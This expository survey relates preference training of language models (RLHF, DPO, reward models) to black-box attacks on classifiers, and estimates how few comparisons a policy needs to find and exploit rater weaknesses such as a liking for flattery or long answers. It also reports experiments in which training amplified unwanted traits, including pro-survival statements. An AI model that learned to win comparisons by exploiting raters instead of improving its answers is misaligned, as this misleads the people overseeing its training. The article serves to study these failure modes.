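In preference training, only the judge is a black box, and the developer can compute the policy's gradients exactly. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019) studied how much this helps in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, using examples such as a program that predicts a number from b input features and is told only the size of its error. A method that randomly alters the program's parameters needs on the order of b²/ε⁴ rounds to bring its average loss within ε of the best possible. A method that randomly alters the predicted number, then uses the known derivative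 to adjust the parameters, needs on the order of 1/ε⁴. With 1,000 features, the first bound is a million times larger.

The advantage can shrink in long tasks, because Vemula and colleagues' bound for the second approach grows with the fourth power of the number of decisions a program makes in sequence. A language model that chooses an answer word by word makes hundreds of decisions.

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons are needed. Each comparison contributes a multiple of one vector, the difference between the two answers' gradients, so a thousand comparisons can move the parameters in at most a thousand independent directions, even in a model with billions of parameters. The random error depends on how widely these differences are spread. In the egg example they lie in a plane, and after 100 comparisons the estimate is typically about 16 degrees from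 the true gradient. A network with ten billion parameters would need no more comparisons to get this close, provided it could change the three answers' log-probabilities independently and equally easily.

Real policies can give vast numbers of answers to many prompts, so the relevant dimension lies between the two dimensions of this plane and the full parameter count. It grows as sampled answers differ in more ways unrelated to the rater's choice.

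Comparing whole answers also makes hesitation less harmful, because sampled answers often differ by more than the tiny steps behind Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong's d² bound. Yu tested the effect of hesitation in simulated control tasks by making 25% of the comparisons wrong. Training collapsed when the errors were spread evenly across all pairs, but was barely affected when they were concentrated on near-ties.

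### Testing changes to the policy itself

Some methods search a policy's parameters without using its gradients, much as an attacker searches pixels. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, alter the parameters slightly, have people compare answers from the old and new policies, and estimate the difference in quality from how often each wins. Their error guarantee contains the term d²/√M, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of parameters and M is the number of human queries for each pair. M would have to grow as d⁴ to keep this term constant, which rules out any direct use for language models.

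Estimating the difference also requires a formula that links win frequency to quality. Zhang and Ying's later method, *Sign-SZPO*, needs only the sign:

1. Add a small random vector to the parameters.
2. Draw a batch of results from the old policy and another from the altered one, and ask the judge which batch is better. Do this several times.
3. Take a majority vote. Move the parameters along the random vector if the altered policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

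This method closely resembles a hard-label attack, applied to a policy instead of an image. Each round uses all its queries on one random direction. Zhang and Ying tested the method only with simulated judges and note that people may struggle to compare large batches.

Experiments on language models suggest that such searches can work far better than the worst-case theory implies. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, using scores instead of comparisons. At each step, they made 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scored each copy on 800 problems, and moved the model along the score-weighted average of the alterations. For most of the training, all 30 copies did worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. Alterations of this size nearly always do damage, but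 those that line up better with the gradient do less, so the relative scores still indicate a useful direction.

Dailey and colleagues estimate that each step moved the parameters about 15,000 times as far at right angles to the gradient as along it. Even HopSkipJump's first estimates, at a cosine of 0.02, were about 300 times more accurate. The model improved anyway because large irrelevant changes to its parameters did little harm. But testing 30 copies on 800 problems took 24,000 graded answers per step, or 12 million over 500 steps. A program can check that many Sudoku solutions, but people could not compare that many answers at reasonable cost.

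In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) needed only two copies of the model per step for several models on tasks marked right or wrong, as long as they did not normalise the scores. Standard normalisation turns any two unequal scores into +1 and −1, which is the same information as a comparison. Training with normalised scores collapsed or made the models worse, so the size of the difference between scores probably matters when each step uses so few copies.

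### Direct preference optimization

Developers usually have a fixed set of recorded comparisons and want to use them many times. Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy on such data without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the average reward r minus β times the drift penalty. The policy that does this best is

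π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the difference is

m = β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)).

Putting m into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers w. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then fits the policy the way developers fit a reward model, by minimising the average of −log σ(m). For one pair, the resulting step is

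β × σ(−m) × (∇log π(w) − ∇log π(l)).

At the start of training, the policy equals π₀, so m is 0 and σ(−m) is ½. DPO's first step on a pair is therefore β times the simplest update. The two diverge as training goes on. DPO's updates shrink on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin, since σ(−m) falls to about 0.05 when m reaches 3. The recorded answers also become less typical of the policy's output, so the average step no longer follows the gradient of the policy's win rate. Zhang and Ranganath proved that lowering DPO's loss need not raise the win rate. They also found that methods which optimise the win rate directly do worse in practice than they should in theory, because the optimisation is difficult.

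DPO can also raise the probability of an answer that no rater has seen. The loss depends only on the gap between w and l, so both can become less likely as long as l falls faster, and the lost probability goes to other answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) cites a case in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increased the probability of "Yes". The problem seems to be worst when the two recorded answers are similar.

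For such pairs, Chen, Chen and colleagues use ComPO, a search with one-bit answers. It makes random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into an update direction. They list Sign-OPT, one of the attacks on image classifiers, among the related methods. A computer answers all the queries from the stored comparisons, so the search can make any number of queries without taking more of the raters' time.

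### A reward model in place of the rater

A reward model also lets training continue without new human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the simplest kind of reward model. A language model converts the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Fitting the weights to comparisons is logistic regression on the difference between two answers' features. LLaMA 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, produces 4,096 features, so the raters' comparisons have to determine at most 4,096 weights.

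Developers usually train the rest of the reward model too, which makes this count less exact. The number of comparisons needed also depends on which answers raters see. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) relates this number to the margin between answers and to how well the comparisons connect them. If no chain of comparisons links two groups of answers, the data provide no common scale for both.

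After training the reward model, the developer can query it as often as computing power allows, so the policy's billions of parameters do not directly add to the number of human comparisons. They do make it easier to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. The usual training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses only the reward model's scores, although the developer could also compute its gradients.

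In Yu's control tasks, training directly on comparisons worked at least as well as first fitting a reward model to them, and it worked better when a sum of per-step rewards explained the comparisons poorly. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, direct training still did worse than PPO with the true numerical rewards.

Developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model, which lets the policy affect its own future training signal. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) models this process as a game between the policy and the reward model, and shows that a failure it calls alignment collapse can arise with pairwise comparisons too.

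### Who or what gives the verdict

The simplest update needs one bit, which can come from a person, another AI model or a program. An automatic check that marks a single answer right or wrong is a label oracle, while an AI judge can act as a comparison oracle. Yu found that AI judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when they compared two results than when they scored each separately, and the gap was larger for the stronger judge.

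In a small trial, Yu trained five policies on a landing task using only an AI judge's comparisons. The task included an extra requirement written in ordinary language. All five policies met the requirement, but they landed far less often than policies trained on error-free comparisons. Nearly every attempt fails early in training, and the judge was close to guessing when it compared two similar failures.

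Liu, Shi and Sun treat AI feedback and automatically checked answers as extensions of a method built on human comparisons. Companies have little reason to publish details of the human preference data that Lambert calls their moat, so it is hard to say what share of training still depends on people. Human comparisons matter most for qualities no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. Even there, an AI judge may make most of the comparisons while people check a sample.

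### Where the parallel with an attack fails

An attack on an image has to stay close to the original photograph, but training has no original answer to preserve, so the policy can change an answer's length, tone and claims all at once. This makes exploitation easier, because there are more ways to win a comparison and raters judge large differences more reliably. The drift penalty is the nearest equivalent to the limit on changes to the image, but it restricts how far the policy's probabilities move and doesn't ensure that the answers remain equally good.

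Training also has to produce one policy for all prompts, whereas an attacker can design a change for a single image. Narrow tricks are therefore harder to learn than broad habits, because a phrase that fools raters about boiled eggs may be useless elsewhere, while evidence for a broad habit adds up across prompts. A habit that wins 51% of the time would be hard to detect in 100 comparisons, but in 100,000 its lead over 50% would be more than six standard errors.

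An attacker chooses each query based on the results of earlier ones, while preference training often uses pairs collected beforehand. In that case, raters don't see the policy's new answers, so the policy can't test new tricks on them, which makes them harder to exploit. But they also can't correct the reward model's mistakes on those answers, so the reward model becomes easier to exploit. An answer that gets a high reward through such a mistake may not even appeal to people.

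Unlike attackers, developers who train on preferences normally don't select queries to expose a rater's weaknesses, which makes exploitation less likely. Mistakes that turn up by chance still affect training, because a false claim that wins a comparison gets the same +½ as a true one.

Finally, a policy can succeed by giving better answers. This makes exploitation harder as long as raters can recognise quality, because good answers compete with misleading ones for the same probability. In the egg example, the advice about cold water gained more probability than the mention of food scientists over the first 100 comparisons. But a better answer can also contain something unwanted.

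### Which answer is better, but not why

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model to demonstrate this. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst were recorded as a pair. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time.

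In the recorded comparisons, winning answers nevertheless contained the word "AI" far more often than losing ones. In 41.2% of pairs only the winner contained it, and in 0.1% only the loser did. When people judged answers under the same procedure, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. A reward model trained on the pairs scored the answer containing "AI" higher in 77% of otherwise similar pairs. After further training with either PPO or DPO, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

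HopSkipJump avoids this problem because the irrelevant parts of its random directions cancel out. But features in a policy's answers often occur together. If good answers usually mention "AI", the word doesn't cancel out, and more comparisons of the same kind strengthen its link to quality. Pairs that differ only in that word would separate the two, but ordinary sampling seldom produces them.

Hahm and colleagues confirmed that this link was responsible. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the word's share did not rise. A slight difference in quality was enough to raise it from 11% to 33% when a reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The same selection method also amplified nine other traits, including promoting brands such as Nike and making statements in favour of the model's own survival.

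An unbiased reward model did not solve the problem. Four independent reward models scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar, but they still scored this policy's answers higher when they contained the word, because those answers were better. Collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model worked better. By the fifth round, the word spread much more slowly, but the answers also improved much more slowly.

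These results show what happens once a policy has linked an unwanted trait to quality. Hahm and colleagues created that link deliberately and leave open whether it arises naturally. Training can also make the trait more common without the link if the reward model already has the bias. When they trained two ordinary models with reward models fitted to the biased comparisons, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

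## How far a limited number of comparisons can steer a model

If raters make N comparisons during a training run, there are at most 2^N possible sequences of verdicts. If the developer fixes everything else beforehand (the starting model, the prompts, the random numbers for sampling responses, and the rule that turns each verdict into an update), each sequence leads to exactly one final model. The run can therefore end in at most 2^N different models, or 1,024 with ten comparisons. This limit holds even if earlier verdicts influence which pairs raters compare later.

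A reward model doesn't raise this limit. It can score millions of new answers, but all its scores follow from the same N bits and add no information about the raters.

InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings of four to nine answers contain at most 150,000 to 610,000 bits of information, or 19 to 76 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with a model of 175 billion parameters. This limits how many different models a training run can produce, but not how much those models can differ from one another. A developer who had prepared two opposite models could use a single comparison to choose between them.

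### What a noisy answer can carry

An answer from an unreliable rater carries less than one bit, because it leaves some doubt about which option is really better. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, it carries at most

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Information theorists call this maximum the capacity.

| Chance that an answer is right | Most it can carry | Most that 100,000 answers can carry |
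|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 100,000 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bit | 53,100 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bit | 18,900 bits |
| 60% | 0.029 bit | 2,900 bits |
| 55% | 0.0072 bit | 720 bits |

With raters who are right 75% of the time, 100,000 comparisons carry at most 2.4 kilobytes of information. The record of their answers can still take 2^100,000 forms, but most of the differences between those forms are due to chance. Real data carries less than the maximum in the table, because a question with a predictable answer adds little information.

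### How many questions it takes to find a weakness

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) uses the same kind of count to prove a limit on attackers. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the method that trained the classifier, but not the training examples. The attacker may ask q yes-or-no questions, then must commit to a rule for altering inputs, with a limit on the size of each change. The rule succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier could. The query complexity of the attack is the smallest q that lets some attacker succeed with 99% probability.

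Let P be the chance that the best single rule, chosen without asking anything, succeeds on a classifier trained on unknown examples. Głuch and Urbanke proved that

q ≥ log₂(0.99 / P).

The proof treats the attack as a tree that branches in two at each question, so q questions lead to at most 2^q endpoints, with one rule at each. No rule works on more than a fraction P of the possible classifiers, so all the rules together work on at most a fraction 2^q × P. For the attack to succeed 99% of the time, 2^q × P must be at least 0.99.

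Głuch and Urbanke's argument about classifiers also applies to raters. The unknown classifier becomes an unknown group of raters, and the rule becomes a habit that wins comparisons without improving the answers. If flattery works on half of all groups, a search needs about one bit to find out whether it works on this one. If no fixed trick works on more than one group in a million, the search needs at least 20 comparisons, and at one in a billion it needs at least 30. Raters are therefore better protected when their weaknesses are harder to predict, but even a very unpredictable weakness adds only a few dozen comparisons to this minimum.

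Twenty questions are enough for a search only if each one rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Someone who can only try tricks blindly, one at a time, needs far more. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) puts the average at 1/ε queries for testers who sample at random in the hope of hitting a rare case of probability ε. For a one-in-a-million case, that means a million queries on average, and about 4.6 million for a 99% chance of success. The actual number for a given weakness depends on how much the tricks have in common. A rater who falls for one compliment will probably fall for others, so a single question can settle many possibilities.

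Głuch and Urbanke also proved that accurate classifiers can be harder to attack, though the guaranteed number of queries grows only logarithmically as the error rate falls. In a favourable case, where training makes an error equally unlikely everywhere, an attack that could fool the classifier on half of all inputs needs at least about 64 queries if the error rate is one in 10^20. The guarantee depends on the attacker being unable to predict where errors occur. If nearly everyone favours longer answers, they make mistakes in the same places, and an attacker who knows this needs no queries.

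Developers could try to make the weaknesses less predictable. Głuch and Urbanke describe a defence that adds randomness to an existing classifier and at most doubles its error rate. However, the number of queries it is guaranteed to withstand shrinks as the square root of the dimension grows. For a photograph with 150,528 colour values, that number is fewer than three, ignoring constants, when the attacker may change the image by a thousandth of the distance between the classes. A rough equivalent in preference training would be to change raters between rounds, which would make the quirks of individual raters less useful to a search but would not address the quirks they share.

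### Finding one feature among a thousand

Suppose raters choose the answer that opens with a compliment 55% of the time when nothing else favours either answer. To detect this preference, an experimenter could flip a coin to decide which answer in each pair gets a compliment, then count how often that answer wins. About 800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the preference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if raters don't care about compliments.

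Testing 1,000 features separately would take 800,000 comparisons, but all of them can be tested on the same pairs. For each pair, the experimenter flips a coin for each feature to decide which of the two answers has it, so every verdict provides evidence about all 1,000 features. The experimenter needs a stricter standard of evidence, since 1,000 tests with a 5% risk each would produce about 50 false alarms. Dividing the 5% by 1,000 keeps the risk of even one false alarm to 5%, and raises the number of comparisons from about 800 to about 2,400. A million features would take about 4,000.

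The capacity table shows that this is fairly efficient. Picking one feature out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, and a 55-to-45 vote carries at most 0.0072 bit, so a reliable method needs at least about 1,400 comparisons.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every pair differs in every feature, and each coin flip is independent of the others.
- The 55-to-45 split is the average over everything else that varies in the pairs.
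- The verdicts are independent, and the raters' tastes stay the same throughout.

Written answers rarely allow this, because an answer of ordinary length has no room for hundreds of separate features, and some of them rule each other out. The more one feature influences a single verdict, the less the others can. With independent coin flips, at most 100 of the 1,000 can each produce a 55-to-45 split. Each such split corresponds to a squared correlation of 0.01 between the coin and the verdict, and the squared correlations add up to at most 1.

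Ordinary preference data is even less efficient. If the two answers differ in a feature in only one pair out of ten, detecting that feature's effect takes ten times as many comparisons, or about 24,000 in the test of 1,000 features. Features of sampled answers also tend to occur together, as the word "AI" did with good answers in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, so a preference for one feature can look like a preference for another.

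But 24,000 comparisons is a small share of InstructGPT's data, and a small preference can start to affect the policy long before it is statistically significant. Small preferences can also add up. In the Bradley–Terry model, a feature preferred 55 to 45 gives an answer a lead of 0.2 in the hidden score. If an answer combined 20 such features without their effects interfering, it would lead by 4 and win 98% of the time.

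### Shortcuts from attacks on classifiers

Attackers reduce the number of queries by searching fewer directions or by starting with better ones. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) tested both ideas on classifiers that report scores. It first limited an attack on small photographs, each with 3,072 colour values, to combinations of a smaller set of random directions, called a random subspace. Adding dimensions beyond about 500 hardly changed the failure rate or the number of queries. The attack therefore needed far fewer dimensions than the image has, but choosing the subspace at random saved few queries.

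Gradients from substitute models worked much better. Yan and colleagues took each search direction from one of several other classifiers and used the target's scores to decide how far to follow it. Against one network, the median number of queries fell from 266 for the best earlier attack to 60, and the failure rate from 1.2% to 0.3%. On ImageNet, the median for another network fell from 300 to 66. The substitutes were useful even when trained on a small set of images that the target had never seen.

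Both shortcuts also work when the attacker sees only labels. Xu and colleagues tested versions of ARS-OPT, their momentum-based attack, that draw random directions from a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, use substitute models, or do both. An image for the Inception-v4 network has 268,203 colour values. The table below shows the average distance from the original image for attacks on that network, where lower is better.

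| Search | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| Subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| One substitute | 14.02 | 3.82 | 13.67 |
| Two substitutes | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |
| Subspace and two substitutes | 20.52 | 3.45 | 8.33 |

With two substitutes, 2,000 queries worked almost as well as 10,000 without any. On the targeted task, substitutes made little difference and the subspace helped most. Adding the subspace to the two substitutes made the untargeted results worse, so the reductions in queries from the two methods don't simply multiply.

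In preference training, the reward model already serves as a substitute for human judgment, and a subspace would be a short list of qualities such as length, warmth and confidence. A developer who varied only these qualities would need far fewer comparisons than one who varied every word, but would miss preferences about anything else.

### One change that works on many inputs

Preference training reinforces behaviours that work across prompts, so the attack it most resembles is a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to almost any image.

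Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *You Only Query Once*, searched for such patterns while querying each image only once or twice. They reduced the number of dimensions by repeating a small tile across the image. On ImageNet, the tile had 27 adjustable values in the one-query attack and 192 in the two-query attack. The two-query attack queries each image in a batch once with a test pattern added and once with it subtracted, then estimates a slope from the difference in results. The one-query attack tries each of several candidate tiles on a different batch and moves towards the tiles that did best.

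Both attacks use the classifier's scores, but the one-query attack uses them only to rank the tiles. A judge who could say which of two batches showed the larger average effect could therefore replace the scores in that attack.

Willmott and colleagues tested the finished patterns on images the search had not used. For each pattern, the table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly without the pattern but got wrong with it.

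| Classifier | Images queried | One query per image | Two queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 500 | 15.1% | 88.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 49.9% | 89.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 83.6% | 90.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 40,000 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 40,000 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

On the digits, 1,000 queries spread over 500 images were enough to find a pattern that worked on almost 90% of new images. This was so easy partly because the attack could change each brightness value by up to 30% of the full range, compared with 5% on ImageNet.

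Forcing one particular wrong label was much harder than forcing any wrong label. On ResNet-50, the two-query attack needed four million queries to get 44% to 52% of images classified as a terrapin, an ocarina or a panpipe. Finding a habit that wins comparisons is more like the untargeted case, because any habit that raters like will do.

Universal attacks are also hard to detect from the queries, because the images can all be different. Likewise, a developer who checks for repeated or nearly identical questions would miss a policy that uses the same flattering tone on thousands of unrelated prompts.

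### What a language model already knows about people

The attacker in Głuch and Urbanke's proof knows how classifiers of a certain type usually turn out, but not which one it faces. A language model is in a similar position with raters. Its training text includes sales copy, apologies, reviews, arguments and the replies they received, which give a lot of evidence about what people find convincing. The model can already learn from this text that people like compliments, so the comparisons only have to make it compliment people more often.

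*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training only 13 numbers in a model with 7.6 billion parameters raised its score on new school maths problems from 76% to 91%. Each number controls a fixed random pattern of changes to the model's layers, and all 13 fit into 26 bytes, or 208 bits. During training, a program marked the model's answers right or wrong. It gave 90,000 marks over three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers to each problem on each pass. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised the score to only 83%.

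They suggest that the difference comes from what the model has to store under each method. A worked solution contains many details that don't matter, and the model has no way to separate them from the ones that do. A mark carries at most one bit, but that bit is about success, and irrelevant details tend to cancel out over many answers.

The gain from 76% to 91% may overstate how much the model learned. In another evaluation by Morris and colleagues, with a different set-up, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on the same type of problem, and training 13 parameters on harder problems raised this to 91.8%. The average over six maths tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all parameters were trained. They also note that the earlier training of this family of models may have included similar problems.

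A maths course would not fit into 208 bits, so the training must mostly have brought out abilities the model already had. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise argues that reinforcement learning changes a model's choices at relatively few points in its answers, and that a small add-on trained on 100 problems can capture the change. These results concern maths problems marked automatically, but a tendency to flatter or to sound certain is probably at least as easy to bring out, since the model has already read countless examples of both. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models need smaller updates, which suggests that steering takes fewer bits as models grow.

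A developer can further reduce the number of comparisons by asking only about pairs whose outcome is uncertain. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with a nine-billion-parameter model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The reward model had 100 small additional networks, each of which predicted the rater's choice, and the researchers asked about the pair on which those predictions varied most. In one example, where the task was to name a comment's sentiment, the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

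This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that standard training on a fixed set of pairs reached with 200,000. Part of the reduction came from updating the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons, so that the pairs always came from a recent policy. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Asghari and colleagues expect a million comparisons with this method to match a billion with standard training.

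A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, acted as the rater throughout the experiment and also measured the final win rate. The search needed only a tenth of the comparisons to learn what this fixed judge preferred, but the results therefore don't show whether the search's answers were better or just exploited the judge's mistakes.

### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to use comparisons is to draw n answers and keep the best one, which takes n − 1 comparisons if the rater never errs. This selects one of n answers, which is only log₂(n) bits. Picking the best of 16 answers takes 15 comparisons and yields 4 bits, and picking the best of 1,024 takes 1,023 and yields 10. In principle, 15 questions that each halved the possibilities could single out one option among 32,768.

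Selecting only the best answer discards much of what raters could tell a developer. When InstructGPT's raters ranked nine answers, each ranking carried up to 18.5 bits of information, while recording only the winner would have captured 3.2 bits.

For a single prompt, selection is still very effective. If the rater makes no errors, 15 comparisons are enough to find the best of 16 answers, which beats a newly drawn answer with probability 16/17, or 94%, whatever the distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties. The next prompt needs another 15 comparisons because selection doesn't change the model. Rater errors reduce the advantage. In a knockout tournament among 16 answers, the best one has to win four matches, and with a rater who is right 75% of the time, it wins all four only 32% of the time.

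Selection can only pick from answers the model already produces. A trick that appears in one answer out of 20 turns up in 56% of batches of 16 answers, but one that appears in one answer out of 1,000 is missing from 98% of them. Training can make a rare success more common in the next round.

Developers also use raters to choose between finished models, which yields much less information per comparison. If one model has a true win rate of 52% against another, it takes about 4,900 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and together those comparisons provide only one bit of information about which model raters prefer.

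### Why hard worst cases don't protect raters

The lower bounds that grow with dimension describe the hardest cases, and a search for an exploit may be an easier one. Głuch and Urbanke show with an example how much the difficulty can vary for the same task, which is to identify which of two parallel lines a point lies on. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each point the label of the closest training example, so each stretch of its decision boundary depends on the few examples nearby. An attacker who learns about one stretch learns little about the next, so the number of queries has to grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. If the decision boundary is a single straight line, the attacker can find two points on it with two binary searches and work out the whole boundary from them, however many training examples were used.

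People's preferences probably combine both patterns. Someone's opinions about particular novels or football clubs are like the nearest-neighbour boundary, because a search would have to test them one by one. A general liking for long, confident answers is more like the straight line, because a few hundred comparisons on any one topic reveal a preference that applies to all of them. A policy trained only to win comparisons can use the general preference alone, so a rater whose tastes are mostly complicated may still be easy to exploit.

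Even a high query complexity would not rule out some attacks succeeding with few queries. Głuch and Urbanke's attacker has to achieve half of the greatest possible damage over all inputs. They point out that the number of queries needed to attack one given input is a separate question, which their bound doesn't cover.

A developer also cannot easily rule out low-effort exploits. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a user who can query a classifier but not look inside it, and who wants to measure how often small changes to the input would cause errors. One query shows whether the classifier gets a given input right, but showing that no small change would fool it may take many more. They proved that a limited number of queries is enough for some classes of classifier, but that no finite number is enough for others,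 including some very simple ones.

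## What comparison-driven search has done to human judgment

Psychologists have used people's choices to search for what those people have in mind, and AI developers have used people's votes to train and select models. Both kinds of work show how closely real raters resemble the ones in the theory. Many of these searches used something other than comparisons, such as sliders, neural networks or thumbs-up ratings, so the source of each search's answers matters.

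### Choices as steps in a sampling algorithm

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of algorithms that draw samples from a probability distribution too complicated to sample directly. The algorithm holds a current item x and proposes a randomly altered version, x*. One standard rule accepts the change with probability

π(x*) / (π(x*) + π(x)),

where π(x) is the probability of x under the distribution. If the change fails, the algorithm keeps x and tries another. After enough steps, it visits each item in proportion to its probability.

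In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths noticed that psychologists describe human choices with a formula that is also used to accept or reject moves in Markov chain Monte Carlo, so they had people choose which moves to accept. Suppose one drawing looks three times as typical of a giraffe as another. Someone who follows the formula will choose the more typical drawing 75% of the time and the other 25% of the time, so the chain of accepted drawings spends three times as long at the more typical one. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with log π as the hidden score, where π is the distribution the chain samples from.

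This sampler depends on people being unsure enough to sometimes choose the worse option, although that uncertainty makes other searches need more comparisons. A person who never erred would accept every improvement and reject everything else, which would turn the sampler into a plain uphill search.

Sanborn and Griffiths first tested the method on categories they had taught people themselves. Fifty people learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. The farmed fish averaged 3.66 or 4.72 cm, depending on the group, while ocean fish were equally likely to be any height within a wide range. Participants then saw two fish at a time and picked the one they thought came from the farm, although neither did. Each person completed three chains of 80 choices, starting from a short, a medium and a tall fish. Most people needed about 20 choices before two of their chains met, so Sanborn and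 Griffiths left those early choices out of the analysis.

In the remaining samples, the average height closely matched the average each group had learned. The spread tended to be too wide, perhaps because people can't judge heights exactly. These results cover only 40 of the 50 participants. One didn't finish, and the other nine had chains that never crossed or reached the edge of the permitted range. The search therefore failed for nearly one person in five, even with 240 choices and a single dimension.

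The second experiment searched nine dimensions of stick-figure animals, such as neck length and head angle. In its full version, eight people each made 999 choices for each of four animals, split between three chains. Most chains needed about 250 steps to settle, including some out-of-range steps that the computer rejected automatically. The averages of the later samples generally looked like the right animals.

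This shows that one-bit choices by real people can steer a search through nine dimensions in a few hundred steps. The choice of dimensions made the search easier, since a small change to a stick figure, unlike one to random pixels, usually gives another plausible animal. The search was not exploitation, because the aim was to find out what people meant by "giraffe", and a figure that looked like a giraffe to them was the right result.

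Sanborn and Griffiths contrast their method with an older one, classification images, which uses people's labels to estimate the decision boundary between two categories. The boundary is where people switch from the label "giraffe" to "horse", but the most typical giraffe may be far from it. A label oracle and a comparison oracle differ in the same way.

### Sliders in place of choices

A choice between two items yields at most one bit. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) replaced this choice with a slider. Each participant sees one item, such as a colour, and moves the slider to change one of its dimensions until the item best fits a given word. The next step does the same for the next dimension. A slider position carries more information than a comparison, but the search still uses only people's answers.

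In the first test, people searched for the colours of eight words, including "lavender" and "eggshell". The colours varied in hue, saturation and lightness. New participants then rated how well the resulting colours matched their words. Colours found with sliders got clearly higher ratings than colours found with choices, and many of the colours found with choices were poor matches. The gap remained when Harrison and colleagues allowed for the extra time that sliders take, changed the size of the proposed steps, or pooled several people's choices.

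The shortage of bits can't be the whole explanation. This colour scale has about 3.7 million settings, so 22 perfectly chosen yes-or-no questions could identify any one of them, and each chain had 30 questions. But the choice method proposed its changes at random, and people hesitate over similar colours.

The table compares searches from both groups of researchers.

| What people judged | Dimensions | Type of answer | Answers per chain | Result |
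|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of farmed fish | 1 | choice | 80 | average height recovered for most people |
| Stick-figure animals | 9 | choice | 333 | averages resembled the animals |
| Colours of words | 3 | choice | 30 | many poor matches |
| Colours of words | 3 | slider | 30 | better matches |
| Pleasant chords | 2 | slider | 40 | peaks at the intervals of Western music |
| Emotion in a spoken sentence | 7 | slider | 21 | ratings levelled off after one pass through the dimensions |
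| Impressions of faces | 10 | slider | 250 | high ratings after one pass through the dimensions |

The search for faces comes closest to exploiting human judgment. A photograph has far too many pixels for people to adjust one at a time, so Harrison and colleagues used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures of people who don't exist. Participants used sliders to adjust the ten main dimensions along which its faces vary, and each step used the average of five people's slider positions. One pass through the ten dimensions, or 50 answers, was enough to produce faces that a new group rated as good examples of words such as "trustworthy" and "intelligent".

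Such a picture shows no real person, so the impression of trustworthiness the search produced had no basis. Harrison and colleagues warn against mistaking such results for facts. If the search adds glasses to make a face look intelligent, it has found a stereotype about glasses. StyleGAN also limited what the search could find, and biases in its training photographs may help explain why so many of the resulting faces were white.

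Fifty answers are very few, but the search had two advantages over preference training. Each answer was a position on a slider, and a network had already reduced the picture to ten useful dimensions.

A limited search of the literature found no experiment that ran a boundary-following attack, such as the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, on people. One obvious obstacle is that a person would have to judge thousands of nearly identical images, all close to the decision boundary, where human answers are least reliable. Researchers who wanted to fool people with slightly altered images have used neural networks to find the alterations.

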